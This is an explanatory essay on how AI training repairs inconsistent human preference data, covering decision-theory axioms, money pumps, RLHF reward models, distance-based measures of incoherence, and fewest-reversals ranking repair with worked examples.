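# How far an AI drifts from human preferences when it repairs their inconsistencies

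## Inconsistent preferences and the reasons to repair them

A set of preferences is inconsistent when no single ordering of the options agrees with every preference in it. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and so is much of the feedback that developers collect to train AI systems. The usual training methods still produce a consistent result, either a ranking of the options or a numerical score for each. A repair is a procedure that turns inconsistent preferences or feedback into consistent ones. Every repair overrides some of the original judgements, and which ones it overrides determines how much of what the person wanted is preserved.

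Suppose one person compares three draft answers to the same question, two at a time, and picks the better one each time. The person judges each pair ten times.

| Pair | Result of ten comparisons |
|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 9, B wins 1 |
| B and C | B wins 7, C wins 3 |
| C and A | C wins 6, A wins 4 |

Each of the thirty judgements is a pairwise comparison, a record that one option is better than another. By majority, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A chain of comparisons that returns to its start is called a cycle. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, because whichever draft it puts first loses to one of the others. Three rankings contradict only one majority each, the fewest possible. Reading from best to worst, A, B, C contradicts the majority for C over A, B, C, A contradicts the one for A over B, and C, A, B contradicts the one for B over C.

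### What a coherent preference has to satisfy

Decision theorists describe a person's preferences with a relation between options, "at least as good as". The person strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two axioms for this relation. Completeness requires the relation to hold in at least one direction between any two options. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The three majorities satisfy completeness but not transitivity. A preference is coherent when it satisfies the stated axioms, which for a plain ranking means being complete and having no cycles.

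With a finite number of options, scores can represent a preference if and only if it is complete and transitive. No scores can match the majorities, because they would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which would give A a higher score than itself.

Preferences can appear complete only because of how developers collect the data. Someone who must pick a winner gives an answer whether or not they hold a preference. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes early language-model projects that used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which ruled out ties, and then reduced each rating to a choice between two outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that further thought would close in one way, those the person could close in several ways, and those that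 nothing would close. In a record of forced choices, all three look like ordinary preferences.

Options with uncertain results need a further axiom, independence. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise must be at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and a technical condition called continuity, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

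Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the version below, someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Asked to choose between Lotteries 1 and 2, many people take the certain $2,400. Asked to choose between Lotteries 3 and 4, many of the same people take Lottery 3. Write u for the utility of a sum of money. Preferring Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 means that

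0.34 u($2,400) + 0.66 u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.66 u($2,400).

The last term on each side cancels, which leaves 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500). Preferring Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 gives the opposite inequality once 0.66 u($0) cancels from both sides, so no utility function can satisfy both.

Yet the two preferences form no cycle. They concern four different lotteries, and the ranking 2, 1, 3, 4 agrees with both, so a repair that only removes cycles would leave the contradiction untouched. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* represents preferences as weighted arrows between options. This works well for sure outcomes but cannot express common human inconsistencies about lotteries. A richer representation can express them, but the essay gives no repair algorithm for it.

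It is also unclear whether the Allais choices need repair. Ending up with nothing may well feel worse when the person could have had $2,400 for certain. The philosopher John Broome has suggested including such differences in the descriptions of outcomes, so that $0 with regret and $0 without it are two different outcomes. This removes the contradiction without changing either choice. But with descriptions this fine, almost any pattern of choices counts as coherent.

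### How comparisons train an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for using comparisons to shape a language model's behaviour. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, which gives each output a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs.

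The scores usually come from a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this idea to pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, choosing the reward function whose predictions best fitted the human labels. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. The formula puts A's chance above one half only when A has the higher score, so no scores can predict all three majorities over the drafts. More elaborate methods have the same limit because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, those that rank several outputs at once, or score them on several dimensions, still make the final decision with single scores or weighted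 sums. Fitting a reward model therefore repairs inconsistent preferences even if nobody on the project decided to repair them.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF covers qualities such as style, where preferences are hard to quantify. When a person's comparisons conflict in these areas, there are no correct answers to check them against.

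### The case for repair

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose the person owns draft A and would pay 10 cents to swap any draft for one they prefer. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the person pays 10 cents each time. The person now has the draft they started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the trader can begin again.

This version fails against anyone who looks ahead. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) works backwards from the last trade. At the third trade, the person would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second trade therefore leads to A minus a fee, which is worse than C, so the person refuses it. Knowing this, the person accepts the first trade and keeps C.

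Gustafsson's improved version, the upfront money pump, puts the fee at the start. The trader first offers to let the person pay a small fee and keep A, which ends the dealing. If the person declines, the trader offers B for A. If they decline again, the trader offers C for A. The person would take C at the last step, so the middle step is really a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between paying the fee to keep A and ending up with B, and a person who prefers A to B by more than the fee pays it. They have paid to keep something they could have kept for free by declining every offer, even though they knew all the offers in advance.

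The argument needs several assumptions. The person must be able to compare packages of drafts and money, and for every swap they prefer, there must be some amount small enough that they would pay it to make the swap. Their choice at each step must also depend only on what is still available, a principle that someone who sticks to an earlier plan would reject. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both that cyclic preferences leave a person open to exploitation and that being exploitable makes the person irrational. Even if both claims hold, the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. It leaves out cases such as a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, where a drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the first and last.

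Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and deny that rationality requires full coherence. They draw on the philosopher Thornley, who observed that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. On this view, it is enough that a person could fill the gaps without contradiction. This is a serious objection to forcing a complete ranking on someone who has none, but it applies less to the person with the three drafts, because filling gaps cannot remove a cycle of strict preferences. In the upfront version, that person could keep A for free only by refusing C at the last step, even though they prefer C to A.

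Even where the money pump succeeds, it does not determine how to repair the preferences. Reversing any one of the three majorities stops the trader. So does adopting the ranking C, B, A, which contradicts two of them, including the 9-to-1 result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that expected utility theory constrains how preferences fit together but does not specify where they should come from.

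Annotators, the people who judge outputs for AI developers, rarely face a trader who could exploit their inconsistent preferences. Exploitation matters more once a system acts on what it has learned. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of an assistant serving a gambling addict who otherwise cares about money but loses it at the casino because of cyclic preferences. The assistant might do better to correct the cycle than to copy it.

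A more ordinary reason for repair is that training needs a single objective. If a system has to return one draft and follows the majorities, it can never settle on one, because another draft beats whichever it selects. This reason supports less repair than most methods carry out. If a fourth draft had beaten A, B and C, the system could return it and leave the cycle among the other three alone. But reward models score every option, including those whose order never affects a decision.

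New information can also make coherent preferences inconsistent. Suppose a buyer prefers supplier X to supplier Y, and Y to supplier Z, then learns that X and Z are the same firm trading under two names. The buyer now prefers the firm to Y and Y to the firm, and has to give up one of these preferences even though neither was careless. An AI system that defines its goals in terms of a model of the world faces the same problem whenever the model changes.

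### Where the contradictions come from

Contradictory feedback has at least three sources, and they call for different treatment.

A slip is a judgement that the person would withdraw on a second look. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an annotator scored the same reply 47 out of 100 once and 1 another time. The reply repeated the prompt word for word, so the annotator probably hadn't read it when they gave it 47.

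A context-dependent judgement is one the person meant but based on whatever considerations the pair or occasion brought to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three cars. Speed stands out when a buyer compares the first and second, safety when comparing the second and third, and beauty when comparing the first and third. Each judgement is sensible, but together they can form a cycle. Some philosophers conclude that transitivity should not apply here. Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with.

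Disagreement between people can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one annotator ranks the drafts A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an everyday example of such disagreement, in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too long.

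Suppose the thirty comparisons in the example came in ten rounds, each covering all three pairs. If the judgments within each round follow some ranking, even a different one each time, at most two of the three can match the majorities, so at most twenty can match over the ten rounds. In the example, 9 + 7 + 6 = 22 match, so at least two rounds must have contained a complete cycle. The figures therefore could not have come from ten coherent annotators judging each pair once, or from one person whose coherent ranking changed from round to round.

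Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how often individual annotators contradict themselves in two feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared the scores each annotator gave to closely similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more, on a 100-point scale, as inconsistent. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent by this measure. The PluriHarms figure is too high, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning and deserved different scores. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the judgements still differed by more than 15 points. One annotator rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

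The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given conflicting scores to exactly the same exchange. They attributed only 4 to task confusion. They classed 14 as judgements formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, which a reader can take as balanced or as evasive. In 25 cases they concluded that the annotator had no real preference, as with one who scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These labels rest on the researchers' reading of the content, and some of the scores for greetings may have been careless. Still, the split is evidence against treating every contradiction as an error with a correct score to recover.

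Some working systems come close to doing that. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for cycles in human labels, and corrects or down-weights the comparisons in those cycles that disagree with a trusted reward model. This is reasonable when a cycle comes from an annotator's mistake, but if it comes from three annotators who disagree, the pipeline would overrule someone who had made no mistake.

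### Drift from the data and drift from the person

A repair can go wrong in two ways. Drift from the data is how far the repaired preference differs from the comparisons the person made. Drift from the person is how far it differs from what the person would endorse after seeing the conflict.

Suppose the person in the example preferred C to A because A contained a factual error that C avoided, and judged the other two pairs mostly on style. When shown the cycle, the person decides that accuracy comes first. They keep C over A and the lopsided judgement for A over B, but give up B over C, which leaves the ranking C, A, B. A repair that matched this ranking would have to overturn a 7-to-3 majority. The ranking closest to the data is A, B, C, which overturns only the narrowest majority, 6 to 4, but puts the person's preferred draft last.

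Someone else could make the same thirty comparisons and, on seeing the cycle, dismiss the 6-to-4 result as wavering between two similar drafts. That person would endorse the ranking A, B, C. Their records are identical, so no calculation based on the comparisons alone can distinguish the two people.

How closely the two kinds of drift go together depends on the source of the contradiction. If the conflicts are occasional random slips, the majority in a large enough sample will usually match what the person would endorse, so staying close to the data is a good policy. The connection is weaker when judgements depend on context, because a nine-to-one majority may only mean that the same consideration came to mind nine times out of ten. The person may even decline to endorse any ranking and say that it depends on what the draft is for, and philosophers dispute whether a coherent preference exists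 in that case. When the comparisons come from several people, no single person's endorsement can settle the conflict.

Drift from the data is also much easier to measure, since it needs only the recorded comparisons. Measuring drift from the person requires going back to show them the conflict. Their answer may be partly new because, as Ghafouri and colleagues stress, people often construct a preference while answering the question.

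## How inconsistency and drift are measured

Comparing repairs by their drift requires a number for it. Researchers who study preferences, rankings and beliefs mostly get one in the same way. They choose a distance d between possible sets of preferences or beliefs, and measure how far the actual set D is from the nearest coherent one:

I(D) = min { d(D, R) : R is coherent }

De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, use this formula for degrees of belief. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, suggest the same approach for preferences, measuring how badly a preference violates an axiom by its distance from the set of preferences that satisfy the axiom.

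I(D) is also the least possible drift from the data under any repair. Every repair returns some coherent R, so d(D, R) cannot be smaller than I(D), and a repair that returns the nearest coherent preference drifts by exactly I(D). This holds only if inconsistency and drift are measured with the same distance, and which repair drifts least can depend on the distance used.

### Counting reversed comparisons

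The simplest distance between two rankings is the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite orders. It can be used to find a consensus among a collection of rankings, by looking for the ranking with the lowest total Kendall distance to them. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) describes this as the most widely documented form of the consensus problem.

In 1962 the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell derived this kind of distance from requirements that *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) restates. Relabelling the options must not change the distance, distances must add up consistently, and the smallest positive distance must be one. The distance must also be a metric, meaning it is zero only between identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, under which going from one ranking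 to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Kemeny's original list had a further axiom, but *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) shows that it is redundant for rankings without ties.

The same count works for the thirty judgements about drafts A, B and C. A ranking's distance from the record is the number of judgements it contradicts. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, and the next best, C, A, B, contradicts 12. The record's incoherence is therefore 10 out of 30, and any repair that returns a ranking must overturn at least 10 judgements.

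The Kendall distance counts reversed pairs and gives each the same weight, which may not match what matters to the person. Nishimura and Ok compare swapping the top two options in a ranking of five with swapping the bottom two. Each swap reverses one pair, so the Kendall distance is the same. But swapping the top two changes the person's choice in eight of the possible sets of options, while swapping the bottom two changes it only when those two are the only options available. Nishimura and Ok propose a distance that counts, across all possible sets, the options a person would choose under one preference but not the other. This distance is 16 for the top swap and 2 for the bottom swap. For an assistant that returns only its best draft, it is closer to what the user would notice.

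The other example concerns missing preferences. It compares a ranking of four options with two alternatives: the same ranking with its second and last options swapped, and no preferences between the four at all. An extension of Kemeny and Snell's distance places both alternatives equally far from the ranking. The choice-based distance is 8 for the swap and 17 for the absence of preferences, so by this measure turning indecision into a ranking is a much larger change than swapping those two options.

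### Choices from more than two options

Annotators sometimes pick the best of several outputs, and different ways of counting inconsistencies can then give different results. The economists Houtman and Maks proposed finding the largest subset of a person's choices that a single preference can explain. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of this subset as a share of all the choices, so a score of 0.941 means 94.1% of them are consistent. The drafts score 20/30 on this measure.

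Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, argue that an index should also reflect how bad each inconsistent choice was. Their swaps index is

I_S = min over rankings P of Σ f(S, a) × (number of options in S that P ranks above a),

where f(S, a) is the share of observations in which the person faced the set S and picked a. When every set is a pair, at most one option can rank above the chosen one, so the swaps index is simply the share of comparisons reversed. With larger sets it can be quite different. Suppose someone's choices fit one ranking of five drafts except for a rare slip. Picking the worst of the five costs four swaps and picking the second best costs one, but Houtman and Maks's method discards a single observation in either case.

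The two methods can even select different rankings. Consider these 26 choices:

| Options offered | Choices |
|---|---|
| Y and Z | Y 4, Z 6 |
| X, Y and Z | X 10, Y 5, Z 1 |

The ranking X, Z, Y contradicts 10 choices and X, Y, Z contradicts 12, so Houtman and Maks's method selects X, Z, Y. But X, Z, Y needs 15 swaps, because each of the five choices of Y from the full set requires two swaps, one for each option ranked above Y. X, Y, Z needs 13, so the swaps index selects it.

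How the mistakes arose determines which is the better guess about the person. Dembo objects that minimising a distance to consistent data has no statistical foundation in itself, and shows that three common indices, including Houtman and Maks's, fail basic tests of robustness and consistency. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the swaps index recovers a person's true preference if, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the sets that contain both. This condition holds if people choose by utility plus independent random error, or occasionally slip and pick at random. It can fail if people overlook some options, because they may then rarely choose a good one.

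A record of paired comparisons with a majority cycle cannot meet this condition, because the true ranking would have to agree with every majority, and no ranking can agree with every majority in a cycle. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the person really prefers the three drafts in the order A, B, C.

### Wavering and cycling

Someone who has no preference between two drafts may pick each one half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, point out that the swaps index gives this person the worst possible score for a single pair, although it is not irrational to choose at random between options one likes equally.

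Their other example compares two people. One assigns utilities of 20, 19 and 18 to three options and chooses between any two with probabilities proportional to their utilities, so they pick the better one only slightly more than half the time. The other tends to choose in a cycle, picking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X 70% of the time each. In one round of all three pairs, the best ranking contradicts an average of about 1.45 of the nearly indifferent person's choices, but only 1.30 of the cyclic person's. The swaps index therefore rates the cyclic person as more rational. Yet the nearly indifferent person follows the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models, so suitable scores could reproduce their choice probabilities exactly.

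Much of the incoherence in the draft example is also wavering. If A had beaten C by 6 to 4 instead of losing by that margin, there would have been no majority cycle, but the best ranking would still have contradicted 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 judgements, only two fewer than with the actual record.

Ok and Tserenjigmid propose an index that separates the two. An option counts as acceptable if the person picks it at least λ times as often as the most popular option. The index is the share of λ values between 0 and 1 for which a transitive preference, which may leave some pairs unranked, could explain the acceptable options. For the drafts, the full cycle remains when λ is above 2/3. Between 3/7 and 2/3, A still ranks over B and B over C, but A and C are unranked, which breaks transitivity. Lower values pass, so the score is 3/7. The person with the 70% cycle also scores 3/7, while the nearly indifferent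 person scores a perfect 1.

### Measuring inconsistency in money

Economists often measure inconsistency by its monetary cost. Chen and colleagues describe several indices for purchases. Afriat's index measures how far every budget would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. The money pump index is the amount a trader could extract from the person's contradictory choices, as a share of spending. The minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of removing enough revealed preferences to break every cycle.

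Frequent contradictions can look harmless when each one loses the person little money. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum found many violations in data on households' food spending, but a trader could have extracted little money from most of them. Apesteguia and Ballester show that Afriat's index can also mislead, because it depends on what the options cost instead of how much the person likes them. It may treat choosing the worst option as less inconsistent than choosing the second best. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which the person with more stable preferences gets the worse score on the same index.

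A person's score on one task also does not reliably predict their score on another. Chen and colleagues compared 1,055 shoppers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months with 22 investment decisions the same people made in an experiment. Consistency in shopping was uncorrelated with consistency in investing on all four indices tested. In a separate experiment, correlations between tasks were moderate. An annotator's consistency in one kind of comparison may therefore be a poor guide to their consistency in another.

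For degrees of belief, the counterpart of a money pump is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by a person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the guaranteed loss by the amount that one side puts at risk, because larger bets produce larger losses.

*How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) applies this to three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. One person gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and another gives each 0.5. Each person's probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1. A gambler can sell the first person $1 bets on the first two outcomes for 60 and 70 cents. At most one bet pays out, so the gambler makes at least 30 cents after putting up 70 cents of their own, a rate of 3/7. The gambler does best against the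 second person by selling all three bets, which guarantees a profit of 50 cents on $1.50 put up, a rate of 1/3.

De Bona and Staffel instead use the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes needed to make the probabilities coherent. This equals the largest loss a Dutch book can guarantee if no single bet has a stake above 1. Both people need changes totalling 0.5, so this measure treats them as equally incoherent.

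A record of which draft won contains no amounts of money, so none of these indices applies to it without asking people further questions. If people also record how strongly they prefer one option, inconsistency can also be measured by the cyclic residual, which is the part of those strengths that no set of scores can reproduce.

### How far a repair can be from the person's preference

So far the distances have measured drift from the data. Under certain conditions they also limit drift from the person. Let T be the coherent preference that the person would endorse, D the recorded data and R the coherent preference nearest to D. By the triangle inequality,

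d(T, R) ≤ d(T, D) + d(D, R).

Since T is coherent, it was one of the candidates for R. The nearest candidate cannot be farther from D than T is, so d(D, R) ≤ d(T, D). Therefore

d(T, R) ≤ 2 d(T, D).

The repaired preference is at most twice as far from the person's preference as the data were.

A single error is enough to reach this limit. Suppose a person ranks A, B, C and compares each pair once, but someone misrecords A over C as C over A. The record is now a cycle, one reversal away from the person's ranking. It is also one reversal away from B, C, A, which contradicts only A over B. If the repair returns B, C, A, it gets two pairs wrong: A over B and A over C. The limit can be reached only when R and T are equally near the data, because if R were nearer, the sum of their distances from the data would be less than twice d(T, D).

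The limit also allows substantial drift in the thirty-judgement example. For the person who would endorse C, A, B on grounds of accuracy, d(T, D) is 12, so the limit is 24. The ranking nearest to the data is A, B, C, at a distance of 10. It disagrees with C, A, B about two of the three pairs, or 20 of the 30 judgements, which is close to the limit.

The guarantee has three requirements:

- **The person must have a coherent preference of the kind the repair can return.** If they regard two drafts as equally good and the repair considers only strict rankings, T is not among the candidates and the argument fails.
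- **The distance must be a metric.** Squared straight-line distance violates the triangle inequality, and the corresponding limit is a factor of four. De Bona and Staffel note that divergences, a broader family of measures, need not satisfy the inequality either.
- **The repair must find the exact minimum.** If an approximate algorithm returns a ranking up to c times as far from the data as the nearest one, the factor rises from 2 to 1 + c.

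Even when all three hold, nobody can calculate the limit from the data alone, because d(T, D) depends on the unknown T. The measured incoherence, I(D), is only a lower bound on d(T, D). A perfectly consistent record, with I(D) = 0, could still be wrong about what the person wants.

A more optimistic conclusion is possible if errors are assumed to be independent of one another. Braverman and Mossel (2007) show in *Noisy sorting without resampling* that when comparisons follow a true order apart from such errors, the order contradicting the fewest comparisons is close to the true one. The independence assumption fits occasional slips better than judgements that depend on context.

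### Whether moving closer to coherence helps

A person who cannot remove every inconsistency might still benefit from removing some. Staffel developed this argument for beliefs. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates it with Joshua, who gives a probability of 0.2 to a coin landing heads and 0.2 to tails. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared gaps between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Joshua's score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whichever way the coin lands. The nearest coherent probabilities by straight-line distance are 0.5 and 0.5, which score 0.5. Each step directly towards them makes Joshua more accurate whichever way the coin lands and reduces the loss that a Dutch book can guarantee.

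But suppose Joshua knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He should then move to 0.2 and 0.8, even though this is farther away than 0.5 and 0.5. (By Manhattan distance, both moves are 0.6.) Konek shows that the shorter move can even lead to worse decisions. Suppose one option pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, and another pays −1 and 6. If Joshua acts on a probability of 0.2 for heads, he takes the second option, whose true expected value is 4.6. After moving to 0.5 he is less exploitable, but he takes the first option, which is worth only 3.8. Babic separately objects that comparing people by their coherence depends too much on luck, because new evidence can make an incoherent person less coherent.

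The case is weaker still for preferences, because no outcome like the coin toss makes them accurate or inaccurate. We could treat the preference that the person would endorse as the truth, but the guarantee of improvement would no longer hold. In the misrecorded example, the data had one comparison wrong, while the nearest coherent ranking had two wrong.

Any weighted average of two coherent sets of probabilities is also coherent, so moving a person's incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set brings them closer to every coherent set, including the truth. Rankings, however, are separate points with nothing coherent in between, so moving to the nearest one can take a person further from the right one.

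The argument from exploitation holds up better, since each cycle a person removes leaves a trader one fewer to exploit. But it gives no reason to prefer the nearest ranking, because breaking a cycle at any point protects the person equally well.

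## Repair by reversing as few comparisons as possible

Fewest-reversals repair returns a ranking that contradicts as few recorded comparisons as possible. If drift from the data means the number of comparisons reversed, no other ranking drifts less. The harder questions are how to find such a ranking, whether there is only one, and which of the person's preferences it keeps.

### From comparisons to a ranking

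The method treats preferences as a directed graph. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from the preferred option of a pair to the other one. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest one. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes a repair in two steps:

1. Remove a minimum feedback arc set.
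2. List the options so that every remaining arrow points down the list, and read off any missing comparisons from the list.

For the three majorities over drafts A, B and C, removing any one arrow breaks the cycle. If we remove the arrow from C to A, the only ranking that fits the other two is A, B, C, which puts A over C and so reverses the removed comparison. This always happens, because if the final ranking agreed with a removed arrow, there would have been no need to remove it.

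The essay proves that these two steps give exactly the rankings that need the fewest edits to the graph, where an edit adds or deletes one arrow. A complete ranking of n options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows. If the graph starts with E arrows and the repair removes m, it must then add enough to reach that total:

edits = m + [n(n − 1)/2 − (E − m)] = 2m + n(n − 1)/2 − E

Only m depends on the choice of ranking, so the ranking with the fewest removals also needs the fewest edits. One reader of niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft of this approach, suggested treating a removal as 1.5 times as bad as an addition. This would not change which ranking is best, because every extra removal forces one extra addition. Penalties affect the choice only if they vary between comparisons.

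Vote counts supply penalties of that kind. This is how the six possible rankings of the drafts compare:

| Ranking | Majorities reversed | Judgements overruled |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 10 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 12 |
| A, C, B | C over A, B over C | 14 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 16 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 18 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 20 |

Three rankings tie at one reversed majority each if the size of the majorities is ignored. Counting the judgements each ranking overrules puts A, B, C first and puts B, C, A behind a ranking that reverses two majorities. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) gives a formula that explains this order. Every ranking overrules at least the minority on each pair, which here adds up to 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 judgements. Reversing a majority adds its margin, which is 8 for A over B, 4 for B over C and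 2 for C over A. When the input is a collection of complete rankings, the ranking with the lowest total is called the Kemeny ranking.

The counts measure how often the person made a judgement, which may not match how much it matters to them. For the person who would endorse C, A, B on grounds of accuracy, suppose each judgement between C and A counts w times as much as the others. The reversed judgements then have a total weight of 4 + 6w for A, B, C and 8 + 4w for C, A, B, so the repair returns the person's own ranking when w is above 2. But only the person can supply the value of w. Another reader of niplav's draft made a similar point, that resolving conflicts in human preferences should eventually draw on what people prefer about their own preferences.

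### When the closest ranking is the likeliest

There is a statistical argument for reversing as few comparisons as possible. Suppose the person has a true ranking, and each judgement matches it with the same probability p, above one half, independently of the rest. If a ranking contradicts k of the thirty judgements, the probability that it would produce this record is

p^(30 − k) × (1 − p)^k,

which is highest for the ranking with the smallest k. If p is 2/3, each further contradiction halves the probability, so A, B, C is four times as likely as C, A, B to have produced the record. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, A, B, C now has a probability of about 75% and C, A, B about 19%.

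Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use a version of this argument to train language models. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and an AI judge compares every pair. Their method removes approximately the fewest comparisons needed to eliminate cycles, then rewards each answer by its wins minus its losses among the comparisons that remain. When they had several leading models judge sets of four answers, 5% to 9% of the sets contained a cycle.

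On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which another AI model judges the answers, a model trained this way scored 52.9%. A model trained on unrepaired win rates scored 51.6%, as did one trained after removing arrows at random. Training on least-squares scores gave 52.5%. The advantage is small given that results varied by about a point between training runs, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer this repair to least squares.

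The theory behind the method assumes that cycles come mainly from random errors. For AI judges, cycles depend at least partly on how developers phrase the question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures the inconsistency of language models by the size of the minimum feedback arc set, and finds that small changes to the prompt affect both their consistency and their answers. For people, the assumption fails when judgements depend on context. The person who cares about accuracy did not make twelve independent mistakes, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate the chance that someone with this record would endorse C, A, B.

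### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

The simplest way to find the closest ranking is to check every possible ranking. Three options have 6 rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Other methods are much faster on many inputs, but the problem is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options, would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

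Madarasi proved that finding the lowest total is NP-hard even with complete rankings from just three annotators, and even when they split two to one on every pair. Peters (2026) independently proved the three-person result in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, using an argument that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) showed in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* that deciding whether a given ranking is a closest one is coNP-complete, so there is no known quick way to confirm in general that a proposed repair keeps as many comparisons as possible.

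Strong agreement makes the problem easy. If more than two-thirds of people agree about every pair, their majorities cannot form a cycle, and the order those majorities give is the only closest ranking. This only holds if each person has a coherent ranking. Someone who judges pairs separately could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time.

Small problems are also manageable because a computer can check every possible ranking. Liu and colleagues work with at most eight answers at a time, which have 40,320 possible rankings, but they still use a faster approximation. It moves any answer that loses to nothing to the front of the ranking and any answer that beats nothing to the back. If neither kind exists, it moves the answer with the most wins minus losses to the front. It then repeats these steps with the remaining answers.

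Each draft has one win and one loss in the three majorities, so this method has no basis for choosing which draft to start with. If it starts with B, it returns B, C, A and gives A the lowest reward, although A beat B nine times out of ten. An approximation that used the vote counts could avoid this.

### Ties between equally close rankings

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* also measures how often several rankings tie for closest, across every directed graph on up to five options and samples of larger graphs.

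| Options | Possible rankings | Average number tied for closest | Graphs with only one closest ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.63 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.91 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 120 | 9.43 | 9.9% |
| 6 (sample) | 720 | 18.14 | 6.2% |
| 7 (sample) | 5,040 | 36.41 | 3.6% |

The number of tied rankings roughly doubles with each added option, but their share of all rankings falls from 44% with three options to under 1% with seven. The repair rules out most rankings but rarely leaves only one.

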